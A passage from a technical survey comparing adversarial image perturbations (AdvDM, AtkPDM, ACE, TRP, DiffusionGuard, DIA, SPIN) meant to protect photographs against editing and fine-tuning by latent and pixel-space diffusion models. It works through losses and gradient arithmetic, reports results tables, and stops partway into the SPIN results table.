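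This comparison cannot show whether the noise predictor is robust, because the denoising loss also reaches the pixels through the encoder. Xue and Chen therefore tested pixel-space diffusion models, which add noise directly to the pixels and have no encoder. They ran PGD with the denoising loss on three latent models and three pixel-space models, then edited the pictures with SDEdit. The latent models were DiT, which uses a transformer as its noise predictor, and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image system that makes a 64 × 64 picture and enlarges it. The table gives the FID of the edits. A large rise from the clean value means the attack worked.

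| Model | Type | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

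DiT and Guided Diffusion are the most informative pair to compare because both were trained on ImageNet and work at the same resolution. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the FID rose by 89 for DiT and by 1 for Guided Diffusion. Guided Diffusion's other scores changed a little more. For example, its structural similarity to the original images fell from 0.66 to 0.57 at that budget, though Stable Diffusion 1.4's fell further, from 0.68 to 0.34.

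The two stages of DeepFloyd IF are weaker evidence. Stage I works on images with 1/64 as many pixels as a 512 × 512 photograph, so there are fewer small pixel changes to add up. Stage II takes a small copy of the image as a guide, and Xue and Chen left that copy unperturbed, so the model could use it to repair the large image. An owner who publishes only a perturbed file would give the user no clean copy.

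Their explanation has two parts. First, the encoder amplifies the perturbation. They cite measurements in which the latent changed up to ten times as much as the pixels. That ratio depends on the scale of the latent, so it would be more informative alongside the usual distance between the latents of two different pictures.

The second part is that a pixel-space model is trained on noise much larger than the perturbation. A budget of 16/255 is about 0.125 on the −1 to 1 scale that many diffusion models use. The noising step in the one-pixel example multiplies the pixel values by 0.8 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the perturbation is at most 0.1, a sixth of the typical noise. This explains why the perturbation is hard to see in the noised picture, but not why PGD fails to find an effective one, since training on random noise need not prepare a network for a deliberately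 chosen perturbation.

Xue and Chen claim that nearly all existing attacks fail on pixel-space models. The scores in the table cover only the denoising loss. They also tried PhotoGuard's attack on the whole generation process and an improved targeted attack. They report that both failed, but support this only with example pictures, not scores. The encoder attack cannot be run on a pixel-space model because it has no encoder.

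### A different loss for pixel-space models

*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses part of the noise predictor as a substitute for the encoder. The predictor is a U-Net, which compresses its input and then expands it, so the middle of the network holds a compact representation somewhat like a latent. The paper's attack, AtkPDM, targets that representation rather than the predicted noise.

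At each iteration, the software adds noise to both the clean and the perturbed picture, using the same step t but separate noise draws. It runs both through the frozen U-Net and takes the features from the middle block. It then treats each set of features as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and raises the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, whose square is

‖μ − μ′‖² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ′^½ Σ Σ′^½)^½)

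The first term grows when the average features move apart. The second grows when the features spread out or vary together in different ways.

Shih and colleagues also replaced the ℓ∞ budget with a limit on how far the picture's features may move, as measured by the image classifier VGG16. After each signed step that raises the attack loss, the attack takes small steps to reduce this distance until the picture is within the limit again. A second version, AtkPDM+, adjusts the picture's latent in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder instead of its pixels, then decodes the result, which keeps the picture looking natural. The model under attack works in pixel space and does not use that autoencoder.

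They tested pixel-space models of churches, cats and faces with 30 pictures each and edited the perturbed pictures with SDEdit. The table shows LPIPS, a distance based on network features that is 0 for identical pictures. The first number in each cell is the distance between the perturbed picture and the original, which the owner wants to be low. The second is the distance between the edits of the perturbed and clean pictures under the same random seed, which the owner wants to be high. Diff-Protect is an earlier method that lowers the denoising loss.

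| Attack | Churches | Cats | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the denoising loss | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.02 |
| Diff-Protect | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.08 |
| AtkPDM | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.40 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.24 |

The first row supports Xue and Chen. Raising the denoising loss badly degraded the photographs of faces, but the model still edited them almost exactly as if they were clean. AtkPDM changed the edits much more, even though it changed the photographs much less.

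AtkPDM differs from the older attacks in both its loss and its budget, and the table alone does not separate their effects. A further test on the churches shows that the gain comes mainly from the loss. With the new budget and the autoencoder used for both losses, the perturbed pictures were equally close to the originals, at an LPIPS of 0.13, but the denoising loss moved the edits by 0.08 and the feature loss by 0.33.

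AtkPDM+ has much less effect on DeepFloyd IF, a large text-to-image system, than on small models that were each trained on a single kind of picture. On DeepFloyd IF it moved the edits by only 0.10, with a perturbation of 0.06. Diff-Protect moved them by 0.36, but with a perturbation of 0.46, which Shih and colleagues reasonably regard as ruining the picture.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Both papers find that PGD on the denoising loss does little to pixel-space models. Xue and Chen infer that diffusion models are themselves robust and that the encoder makes latent models vulnerable. But Shih and colleagues show that a noise predictor without an encoder also has a weakness, one that PGD on the denoising loss doesn't exploit. The broad claim in *Pixel is a Barrier* is therefore too strong.

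The narrower claim that latent models are easier to attack still holds, and the best evidence for it is in the reply by Shih and colleagues, who also ran AtkPDM against a latent model. On churches, a perturbation of 0.24 moved the latent model's edits by 0.74, while a perturbation of 0.26 moved the pixel-space model's edits by 0.40. Cats and faces show a similar gap. The evaluation settings for the latent model came from earlier work and may not match the others exactly, but the edits moved nearly twice as far for about the same visible change.

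The results also do not show that a pixel-space model fails within the budgets that Xue and Chen used. A limit on VGG16 features does not limit any single pixel value, and in AtkPDM one signed step can change a value by 50/255 or 100/255 before the correction. Shih and colleagues do not report a test of the feature loss inside an ℓ∞ ball of 16/255, which would settle the question.

An image owner worried about Stable Diffusion can attack its encoder whichever paper is right. The dispute matters more if the person editing the image has a pixel-space model, since Xue and Chen use such models to clean perturbed images before editing. Shih and colleagues tested their perturbations against cropping, JPEG compression and cleaning with a latent model, but not against cleaning with a pixel-space model.

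## Raising the denoising loss

The main alternative to an encoder attack is to raise the denoising loss, which uses the noise predictor as well as the encoder. Liang and colleagues call their version AdvDM, and several later attacks are variations on it.

### From an improbable image to the training loss

AdvDM starts from the aim of finding an image that the model considers improbable. The owner wants the δ that minimises p(x + δ), with no entry of δ larger than ε, where p(x) is the probability density the model gives to image x. A diffusion model arrives at x through a chain of noisier images x₁, …, x_T, so p(x) is an integral over every possible chain:

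p(x) = ∫ p(x, x₁, …, x_T) dx₁ … dx_T

Nobody can compute this integral for real images. But the forward process has a simple formula for the probability q of each chain it produces. Averaging over chains drawn from q gives the upper bound B mentioned earlier:

B(x) = average of log [ q(x₁, …, x_T | x) / p(x, x₁, …, x_T) ] = −log p(x) + K

K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the chains produced by noising x with those by which the model would have generated x. An attack that raises only K merely loosens the bound.

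Liang and colleagues derive B from p through a series of equalities, one of which is not exact, because minimising the average of p over chains is not the same as maximising the average of −log p. The step that introduces q is sound, because the forward process adds noise of a fixed size, so the average of log q is the same for every image.

B splits into one denoising loss for each step t, each with its own weight. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights for training, and AdvDM drops them too. This doesn't change AdvDM's updates, because each iteration uses a single t and only the signs of the gradient, which stay the same when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number. The weights would matter if AdvDM averaged gradients over several draws of t before taking the sign, or if it added a second loss, as Mist does.

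For a latent diffusion model, the attack runs as follows:

1. Encode the current image to get its latent.
2. Draw a step t, with every step equally likely, and fresh noise n. Mix them with the latent to get zₜ.
3. Run the noise predictor on zₜ and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the noise predictor and the encoder, take a signed step up and project.
5. Go back to step 1, for 40 iterations by default.

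The paper's pseudocode uses the length of the residual, while training uses the squared length. Both give the same signed step when the gradient is computed from one draw.

### What one noise draw does to a step

In the one-pixel example, the gradient was −0.48 when the noise draw was 1. Other draws give different answers for the same pixel and the same weights:

| Noise draw n | Noised latent zₜ | Predicted noise | Residual | Pixel gradient |
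|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.64 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.76 |

At n = −1 the gradient changes sign, and the attack brightens the pixel instead of darkening it. In general the gradient is 0.64 − 1.12n, so its average over standard normal noise is +0.64, the opposite sign from the first draw. It depends on n because backpropagation starts from the residual, which includes the noise. The random part here has a standard deviation of 1.12, almost twice the average that the attacker is trying to estimate.

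Taking the sign makes this worse in one respect. The gradient is far larger for n = −1 than for n = 1, but both draws move the pixel by α. Single-draw signed steps therefore tend to follow the sign of most draws, not the sign of their average. In this example the two signs match, since 72% of draws have the right sign. If a pixel value had many small positive gradients and a few very large negative ones, the two signs could differ, and the attack would then tend to move that value the wrong way.

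When most draws give the correct sign, a smaller step size reduces the effect of the remaining noise. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, a long run leaves the pixel at its best value of 0.53 about 63% of the time. About 13% of the time, the pixel ends up darker than the original because too many of the last few draws gave the wrong sign. With α = 0.005, that chance falls well below 1%, because each wrong sign moves the pixel much less. The owner could also average four draws before taking the sign, which would raise the share of correct signs from 72% to 87% but take four times as much computation per step.

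### The test on LSUN

Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM on LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. They took 1,000 pictures each of cats, sheep and aeroplanes, at 256 × 256 pixels, and perturbed them with a budget of 8/255. They divided each set into groups of five and used textual inversion to learn a new word for each group, with 5,000 training steps per word. Then they generated 50 pictures from each word. This test produced the jump in FID from 39 to 170 for aeroplanes mentioned earlier.

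A smaller test on 100 aeroplane pictures compares AdvDM with other methods that use the same perturbation budget and number of steps. A strong attack gives a high FID and low precision.

| Attack | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0.547 |
| PGD on an image classifier | 57 | 0.306 |
| Untargeted encoder attack | 175 | 0.023 |
| Denoising loss, without new draws | 164 | 0.042 |
| AdvDM | 186 | 0.037 |

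A perturbation made to fool a classifier hardly changes the FID, though it lowers the precision. Drawing new noise at each step strengthens the attack, but by less than the one-pixel example might suggest, since the attack without new draws already causes most of the degradation.

The encoder attack comes close to AdvDM on FID and is slightly stronger on precision, although it never uses the noise predictor. Liang and colleagues argue, based on example pictures, that the scores miss a difference between the attacks. After the encoder attack, the generated pictures had noise in the background but the aeroplanes were mostly intact, while AdvDM changed the aeroplanes' shape and colour. As in Xue and Chen's comparison of the two losses, the scores cannot show how much of the effect comes from the noise predictor and how much from the encoder.

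### Skipping the noise predictor's derivative

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, concluded that the noise predictor contributes very little. Liang and Wu, who created Mist, co-wrote the paper. The team ran PGD directly on the latent, bypassing the encoder, with a budget nearly ten times as large as for pixels. The predicted noise still looked reasonable, and edits still resembled the picture. They also took images perturbed by earlier attacks and encoded and decoded them without any denoising. The results had the same blurring, colour patches or target patterns as the edits. This evidence consists entirely of example pictures, but it is consistent with the table above.

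If the noise predictor matters so little, the owner is wasting most of the computation. Written out in full, the gradient for one draw is a product:

∇L = 2 × residual × (∂n̂/∂zₜ) × aₜ × (∂E/∂x)

The second factor is the Jacobian of the noise predictor, the table of derivatives showing how each predicted noise value changes with each value of the noised latent. Xue and colleagues leave it out, an idea that comes from score distillation sampling (SDS), other researchers' technique for making 3D objects with an image model. In the one-pixel example the factor is 0.5, so leaving it out doubles the gradient from −0.48 to −0.96 without changing its sign. In Stable Diffusion the factor is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix that mixes the latent values, so leaving it out can change the signs of many gradient values.

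The software still runs the noise predictor forwards to get the residual, then feeds the residual into the encoder's backward pass as if it were the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent. Because the software doesn't backpropagate through the noise predictor, it doesn't need to store that network's intermediate results. For 100 steps on a 512 × 512 image, this cut the time from about 65 seconds to 30 and the memory from about 16 gigabytes to 8.

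The shortcut barely weakened the attack. The denoising loss rose along nearly the same curve as with the full gradient. On the lightest of three SDEdit settings, the edits had an FID of 243 with the shortcut and 252 with the full gradient, compared with 62 for clean pictures. The LPIPS distance was 0.511 with both methods.

### Lowering the loss instead

Xue and colleagues then reversed the sign of the step, so that the perturbation made the picture easier to denoise. If more loss meant more damage, lowering the loss should have helped the model user. The table shows the results for light SDEdit edits with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The last column comes from a survey in which 53 people ranked the attacks by how well they protected a picture, from 5 points for first place to 1 for last.

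| Attack | FID | LPIPS | People's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.092 | 1.16 |
| Raising the loss (AdvDM) | 252 | 0.511 | 2.03 |
| Lowering the loss, full gradient | 199 | 0.604 | not included |
| Lowering the loss, with the shortcut | 206 | 0.535 | 4.34 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 342 | 0.540 | 3.23 |

Lowering the loss is a weaker attack than raising it by FID but a stronger one by LPIPS, and people ranked it above every other attack in the survey. It blurred the edits, while raising the loss made them distorted and garish. People also found the perturbation itself more natural (4.55, compared with 2.94 for AdvDM), because it tends to follow edges already in the picture. Shih and colleagues tested this attack on pixel-space models under the name Diff-Protect.

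Xue and colleagues' explanation uses another Kullback–Leibler divergence, between noised copies of this one latent and the model's whole distribution of noised latents. The shortcut's gradient is, up to a weighting, the gradient of this divergence. Lowering the divergence pulls the latent towards those that are typical under the model. If the model had simply memorised its training data, adding noise would blur the memorised pictures together, and the pull would be towards their average, which is a blurry picture. Real models do not simply memorise, so this account is idealised, but it predicts the kind of damage that people saw.

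Lowering the loss is a bad idea when the model user fine-tunes. For textual inversion, Xue and colleagues gave it one star out of three and gave raising the loss three stars. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, found that lowering the loss can even help the model imitate people. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of faces and scored how well the resulting pictures reproduced each person. The score was 0.443 with clean photographs and 0.498 after the loss-lowering attack, so the "protected" photographs led to slightly better imitations. Fine-tuning works by lowering the denoising loss on the photographs, which the owner had already begun to do by altering them.

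### Giving the errors a common direction

A high loss also does not guarantee much damage. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, argue that AdvDM aims at the wrong thing. It looks for images that the model finds improbable, but an improbable image need not be an ugly one, and the owner wants the model user to get ugly pictures. They replaced the untargeted loss with a target:

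minimise the average of ‖n̂(zₜ) − τ‖²

Here τ is the latent of a target picture. The method is called ACE, for "attacking with consistent errors". The formula looks odd because n̂ is supposed to estimate noise, while τ represents a picture. The attack can shift every prediction a little towards τ, though a small perturbation would never make the noise predictor output τ itself whatever noise goes in. As a result, the model's errors on all of the protected images contain traces of the same pattern.

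Zheng and colleagues chose Mist's repeating pattern as the target after looking at research on what people find visually unpleasant, such as high-contrast stripes and overly busy textures. Increasing the pattern's contrast made the attack stronger. Repeating the motif more often also strengthened the attack up to a point, then weakened it. When they used a photograph of a face or an ordinary painting as the target instead, ACE still left visible texture in the generated pictures, but the effect was much weaker.

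With a budget of only 4/255, ACE damaged SDEdit edits more than AdvDM did. The structural similarity between the edited and original face photographs was 0.88 for clean pictures, 0.81 after AdvDM and 0.73 after ACE. For paintings, the figures were 0.62, 0.30 and 0.23. Unlike AdvDM, ACE also alternates its attack steps with short bursts of fine-tuning, so the difference can't be attributed to the losses alone.

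To explain why a common target would help against fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues propose a hypothesis:

1. The perturbation gives each protected image a residual that contains some pattern.
2. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, and the model can do this by learning to add the reverse of that pattern to its predictions.
3. The model keeps adding the reversed pattern when it generates new pictures, where there is nothing for it to cancel, so the pattern becomes visible.

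The errors should point the same way across images so that they don't cancel out in training. Suppose the user trains on N images whose residuals e₁, …, e_N all have length m, and the model can learn only one correction b to apply to all of them. The b that minimises the sum of ‖eᵢ + b‖² is minus the average of the residuals. If the residuals all point the same way, b has length m. If they point in unrelated directions, which are nearly at right angles in a space of 16,384 dimensions, they mostly cancel and b has length about m/√N. That is half of m with four training images and less than a quarter of m with 20. An untargeted attack may therefore produce larger errors on each image than a targeted one and still change the model less.

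The direct evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Zheng and colleagues compared the original model's residual on protected images with the fine-tuned model's residual on clean ones. For ACE the cosine similarity was −0.30, where −1 means exactly opposite patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. The sign is as predicted, and the value is further from zero than two unrelated arrays of 16,384 numbers would give, but most of the fine-tuned model's error remains unexplained. The paper's formulas define both quantities as squared lengths, which have no direction, so the cosine makes sense only for the residuals themselves. A real model can also learn a different correction for each image, which the algebra above does not allow.

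### Projecting onto a target residual

Park and colleagues took this hypothesis as their starting point and asked which loss follows from it. When the user fine-tunes on a protected image, the gradient for the weights is

∇L with respect to w = 2Jᵀr

where r is the residual on that image and J contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. J depends on which weights the user decides to train, and the owner does not know that. At the start of fine-tuning, r is the same whatever the user decides. So Park and colleagues work on r alone, using the frozen surrogate.

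They also use a target picture, but the direction they take from it is its residual, r_target, and not its latent. They compute this once, with an empty prompt, as an average over 20 steps with five noise draws each, and then use the same array for every image they protect. Copying ACE's squared error would mean minimising ‖r − r_target‖², which expands to

‖r‖² − 2⟨r, r_target⟩ + ‖r_target‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term is a constant. The middle term measures alignment, and minimising the expression favours a residual that grows in the target's direction. The first term is the denoising loss, which minimising the expression pushes down. Minimising the squared error therefore steers the model's errors towards the target but also makes the image easier to learn, which is what went wrong with the loss-lowering attack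 on faces.

The target residual projection loss (TRP) keeps only the alignment:

L_TRP = −⟨r, r_target⟩ / ‖r_target‖

This is minus the length of the part of r that lies along the target direction. Minimising it makes that part as long as possible without penalising the rest of r.

A residual with two entries shows how the squared error and the projection differ. Let r = (1, 3), so that the denoising loss is 10, and let r_target = (2, 0). The squared error is lowest when r equals the target, so minimising it moves r along (1, −3), which mostly shrinks the second entry. Moving halfway to the target takes r to (1.5, 1.5) and cuts the denoising loss to 4.5. A move of the same length under the projection follows the target direction to about (2.6, 3) and raises the denoising loss to about 15.7. Optimising the squared error would also stop once r reached the target, while optimising the projection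 continues until the budget runs out.

This is probably close to the real situation. Averaging over 100 combinations of step and noise cancels much of the random part of r_target, so r_target is likely to be much shorter than the residual of any single draw. If so, minimizing the squared error mostly shrinks r.

The projection also makes the steps less noisy. Backpropagation starts from the fixed array r_target/‖r_target‖ rather than from the residual, which contains the noise draw, as it does for the denoising loss. In the one-pixel example, the residual is 0.8x − 0.7n. If the target residual is positive, the quantity to raise is the residual itself, and its gradient with respect to the pixel is 0.8 for every n. The pixel moves to 0.52, then to 0.53, and stays there. In a deep network, the first and most erratic factor in the product no longer varies, but the noise still affects the later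 factors, so the steps will be less steady than in this example.

### Six results from one loop

Park and colleagues compared the losses in otherwise identical PGD loops with a budget of 12/255. They protected four photographs of each of ten people, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each person's photographs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After fine-tuning, they generated 16 pictures per person.

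The identity score is the share of those pictures in which software can find a face, multiplied by the average similarity of those faces to the real person. The style score comes from the same experiment on the work of ten artists. For both scores, lower means better protection. The residual lengths are for the face photographs before fine-tuning.

| Loss | Residual length | Identity score | Style score |
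|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 40.5 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Untargeted (AdvDM) | 57.4 | 0.346 | 0.383 |
| Squared error to the target's latent (ACE) | 48.5 | 0.255 | 0.311 |
| Projection, with ACE's direction | 51.4 | 0.247 | 0.307 |
| Squared error to the target residual | 33.2 | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| Projection onto the target residual (TRP) | 52.1 | 0.069 | 0.157 |

AdvDM raises the denoising loss the most of the six methods. It increases the length of the residual from 40.5 to 57.4, which roughly doubles the loss because the loss is the square of that length. But the identity score falls by only 15%. TRP raises the loss by about two thirds and cuts the identity score by 83%. For fine-tuning, the size of the denoising loss is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

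As the expansion predicts, the squared error to the target residual leaves the residual shorter than that of a clean photograph. On faces, it protects less well than AdvDM. The direction of its errors does not explain the weaker protection, since after fine-tuning, the model's residuals on the protected photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.39 with the target residual, compared with 0.37 for TRP.

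It is less clear why the target's residual is a better direction than its latent. Using the projection with ACE's direction gives almost the same result as ACE. Park and colleagues say the target residual lies in the same space as the residual they want to change. That is reasonable, but a latent is an array of the same shape, and they don't test which property of the residual makes the difference. The results are consistent with the hypothesis about a shared error pattern. But the cosines above come from the protected photographs, not clean ones, so the results don't test the hypothesis's last step, in which the model carries a reversed pattern into new pictures.

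The gap between TRP and the rest is too large to be explained by the choice of ten people alone, but it calls for some caution because Park and colleagues both invented the winning loss and ran the comparison. The surrogate and the model they fine-tuned were also both Stable Diffusion 1.5, the easiest case for any attack. The table shows ACE without its alternating fine-tuning. With it, ACE improved from 0.255 to 0.224 on the same people, still more than three times TRP's score.

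Two perturbations with the same budget can also differ in how visible they are. Park and colleagues used TRP to train a network that produces perturbations in about a second. At the full budget, its perturbations were more visible than those of the older methods. When the team scaled them down to a similar visibility, the identity score over 20 people rose from 0.061 to 0.084, so most of the protection remained.

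### How the two losses respond to the budget

Park and colleagues also varied the budget for the two losses that use the target residual. The table gives results for the same ten people, whose clean photographs had a residual length of 40.5 and an identity score of 0.406.

| Budget | Squared error: residual length | Squared error: identity score | Projection: residual length | Projection: identity score |
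|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.6 | 0.434 | 43.0 | 0.405 |
| 4/255 | 36.9 | 0.464 | 46.0 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 34.5 | 0.457 | 49.8 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 33.2 | 0.360 | 52.1 | 0.069 |
| 16/255 | 32.5 | 0.316 | 53.7 | 0.035 |

With the squared error, a larger budget makes the residual shorter. At budgets up to 8/255, the perturbed photographs are better training material than the clean ones, as they were after the loss-lowering attack. At larger budgets, the identity score drops below its value for the clean ones, perhaps because the remaining errors point increasingly towards the target.

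With the projection, every increase in the budget improves protection, but by uneven amounts. A budget of 2/255 gives almost no protection, and the style score on paintings is slightly higher than for clean work (0.428 compared with 0.414). Most of the gain comes between 4/255 and 8/255, where the identity score falls from 0.338 to 0.134 although the length of the residual grows by only 8%. At 4/255, the budget that Zheng and colleagues chose after asking artists how much visible change was acceptable, the projection lowers the identity score by about a sixth.

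## Attacking the sampler and the attention layers

An encoder attack uses only the latent, and the denoising loss depends on only one of the dozens of noise predictions in an edit. Later predictions can repair part of the damage. An owner with enough computing power can instead run the whole edit inside the attack and optimise the input pixels for their effect on the final picture.

### Running the whole edit

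Salman and colleagues did this in PhotoGuard's diffusion attack. They treat the editor as a single function f, which takes a photograph and returns the edited picture, and minimise

‖f(x + δ) − y‖²

where y is a target picture such as plain grey. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Encode the current photograph, denoise it under a prompt that the owner has chosen, and decode the result.
2. Compute the squared distance between the result and y.
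3. Backpropagate that distance through the decoder, the denoising steps and the encoder.
4. Take a signed step down and project.

The prompt is part of f, so the perturbation has to counteract it too. With this attack, the tennis photograph no longer showed the wedding suits that had still appeared under the encoder attack.

Backpropagating through the denoising steps takes a lot of memory. In image-to-image editing with K steps, the gradient is, up to a constant,

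(f − y) × (∂D/∂z) × J_K × … × J₂ × J₁ × (∂E/∂x)

where Jₖ is the Jacobian of step k and describes how the latent after that step changes with the latent before it. To multiply by Jₖ, the software needs the intermediate results that the noise predictor computed during step k, and it has to keep them until the backward pass gets there. Memory therefore grows in proportion to K. In the measurements by Xue and colleagues, storing one pass of Stable Diffusion's noise predictor took about 8 gigabytes, on top of about 8 for everything else. At that rate, four steps would fill the 40-gigabyte card that Salman and colleagues used, and their edits took 100 steps.

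They therefore backpropagated through only a few steps. The truncated gradient omits how the other steps respond to the perturbation, including any correction of its effects, but the attack still worked. In their 2023 test of 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID between edits of perturbed and clean photographs was 82.6 for random noise, 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the diffusion attack. Random noise barely changed the edits, so 82.6 is effectively the baseline. The encoder attack raised the FID by 48 over that baseline, and the diffusion attack raised it by 85.

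The test by Salman and colleagues favours the owner in one respect. For each photograph, they searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean version, then reused it on the perturbed version. A real user has only the perturbed photograph and can search for a seed that works on it.

### The mask and the first denoising step

In inpainting, the user's mask determines how much of the perturbation reaches the model. An inpainting model receives a noisy latent, the mask, and a copy of the photograph that contains only the part the user wants to keep. If the user keeps a face and repaints everything else, the perturbation outside the face has no effect.

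Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, designed an attack for this situation. They observed that an ordinary diffusion model produces only rough outlines in its first denoising steps, while an inpainting model draws a detailed face in the very first one. They think this comes from fine-tuning, which rewards the model for reproducing the part of the photograph it can see. An owner can therefore attack the first step alone. DiffusionGuard raises

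‖n̂(z_T, T, c, M, x + δ)‖²

which is the squared length of the first noise prediction. Here z_T is pure noise and M is the mask. The loss involves no target picture, and each iteration runs the noise predictor only once. (The paper's update formula has a minus sign, which would lower this quantity, but its stated objective is to raise it.)

Choi and colleagues chose this loss because it worked better than the alternatives. One possible reason is the factor −bₜ/aₜ, which converts an error in the predicted noise into an error in the implied clean image. At the first step aₜ is close to zero, so a small error in the noise becomes a large error in the image.

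The owner does not know which mask the user will draw. Choi and colleagues assume only that the owner and the user consider the same region sensitive, usually a face. The attack starts from one mask around that region and moves its outline inwards by a random amount at every iteration, so the perturbation has to work for many similar shapes.

The test used 42 pictures, most of them celebrity portraits, with five masks and ten prompts per picture, for a total of 2,100 edits. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and equal computing time. The main score uses CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure whether an edit changes the picture in the direction described by the prompt. Unprotected pictures scored about 24. On the mask used during the attack, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack lowered the score by 3.2 points and DiffusionGuard lowered it by 5.5. On the four other masks, the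 reductions were 1.0 and 2.5. AdvDM, which perturbs the whole picture without using a mask, lowered the score by only 0.02 on those four masks.

DiffusionGuard is the stronger attack in both cases, but it still loses more than half of its effect when the mask is new. It is also faster, changing the edits about as much in 11 seconds as PhotoGuard did in 90. When Choi and colleagues ran all the losses with one fixed mask, the first-step loss still beat those of PhotoGuard and AdvDM on most scores, so varying the mask does not account for the whole improvement.

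### Deterministic inversion

SDEdit adds random noise to a photograph before denoising it. Other editing tools compute the noise from the photograph itself. They rely on DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding fresh noise between steps, so that each latent determines the next. A user can run it in reverse to find an array of noise that regenerates the photograph, and then denoise that array under a new prompt. The edit keeps more of the original this way. One step of the inversion is

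zₜ₊₁ = aₜ₊₁·(zₜ − bₜ·n̂)/aₜ + bₜ₊₁·n̂

The fraction is the clean latent that the noise prediction n̂ implies. Strictly, n̂ should come from the noisier latent zₜ₊₁, but the software has not computed that yet, so it uses zₜ, which introduces a small error.

An image owner can disrupt this procedure more easily than SDEdit, because it adds no random noise to mask the perturbation and errors in one step carry over into the next. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) proposes two attacks on it. DIA-PT increases the distance between the photograph's latent and the noise array at the end of the inversion. DIA-R also denoises that array and increases the distance between the reconstruction and the original photograph, since a faithful edit depends on an accurate reconstruction.

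Both attacks need gradients through a chain of steps, and DIA-R needs them through two chains. Hong and colleagues reduce the memory needed by splitting up the backward pass. The software runs all the steps, saving only the latent after each one, then works back from the last step to the first. At each step it reruns the noise predictor from the saved latent, multiplies the gradient by that step's Jacobian and discards the intermediate results. This takes only the memory of a single step, however long the chain is, but every step has to be run forwards twice. Since this method gives the full gradient, an owner who truncates the chain today does so to save time.

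Hong and colleagues tested both attacks on 700 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. One of their scores measures how far an edit departs from the original photograph's structure. It averaged 0.025 for clean photographs, 0.077 after PhotoGuard, 0.094 after AdvDM, 0.106 after DIA-PT and 0.125 after DIA-R.

The advantage depends on the editing method. In one combination, DIA-R lowered the CLIP similarity between the edits and their prompts from 25.5 to 15.1, while AdvDM lowered it to 19.0. With plain DDIM editing, an encoder attack called PID did better than either version of DIA, although its perturbation was much more visible. In two of the nine combinations, no attack lowered the similarity by even 0.1. Hong and colleagues explain that these two combinations fail to preserve the original content even when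 the photograph is clean. Because such edits depend little on the photograph, perturbing it has little effect on them.

Users can also weaken these attacks by accident, since the number of denoising steps is an ordinary setting in editing software. All of the attacks did less damage when the edit used more steps, because smaller steps give the model more chances to repair the damage. The two DIA attacks remained the strongest at 1,000 steps.

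### Estimating the edit in one step

*SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the finished edit early and skips the rest of the chain. The estimate is the fraction in the inversion formula, (zₜ − bₜ·n̂)/aₜ. In the one-pixel example, where the noised latent was 1.4 and the predicted noise 0.7, it is (1.4 − 0.6 × 0.7)/0.8 = 1.225, while the true value is 1. For a model that predicts a velocity v̂, the estimate is zₜ − t·v̂. Early in generation, an ideal model's estimate is the average of all the clean latents that could still result.

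The attack edits the clean photograph once, in full, and keeps the final latent as a reference. Every PGD iteration then does the following:

1. Run the beginning of the edit on the perturbed photograph.
2. Add four different draws of noise to get four neighbouring latents.
3. Estimate the clean latent from each of the four in a single step.
4. Compute the average cosine distance between these estimates and the reference, and take a signed step that raises it.

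The attack uses the same four noise draws throughout, so its loss does not jump between iterations as AdvDM's does. Gu and colleagues branch early in the process. Branching later makes the estimates more accurate, but by then the four versions differ less and the outcome is harder to change.

The tests of SPIN used 500 pictures, a budget of 8/255 and two editors: InstructPix2Pix, an older diffusion model that follows written instructions, and an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3. For each picture, the attack used one instruction, and the test added five new ones. Two vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures) judged whether each edit had failed, either by not following the instruction or by being too distorted to use. A failure counted only if both models agreed. The table gives some results for Stable Diffusion 3. LPIPS is the distance between edits of the clean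 and perturbed pictures, and the owner wants it to be high.

| Attack | LPIPS, same instruction | LPIPS, new instructions | Failed edits, same instruction | Failed edits, new instructions | Seconds per picture |
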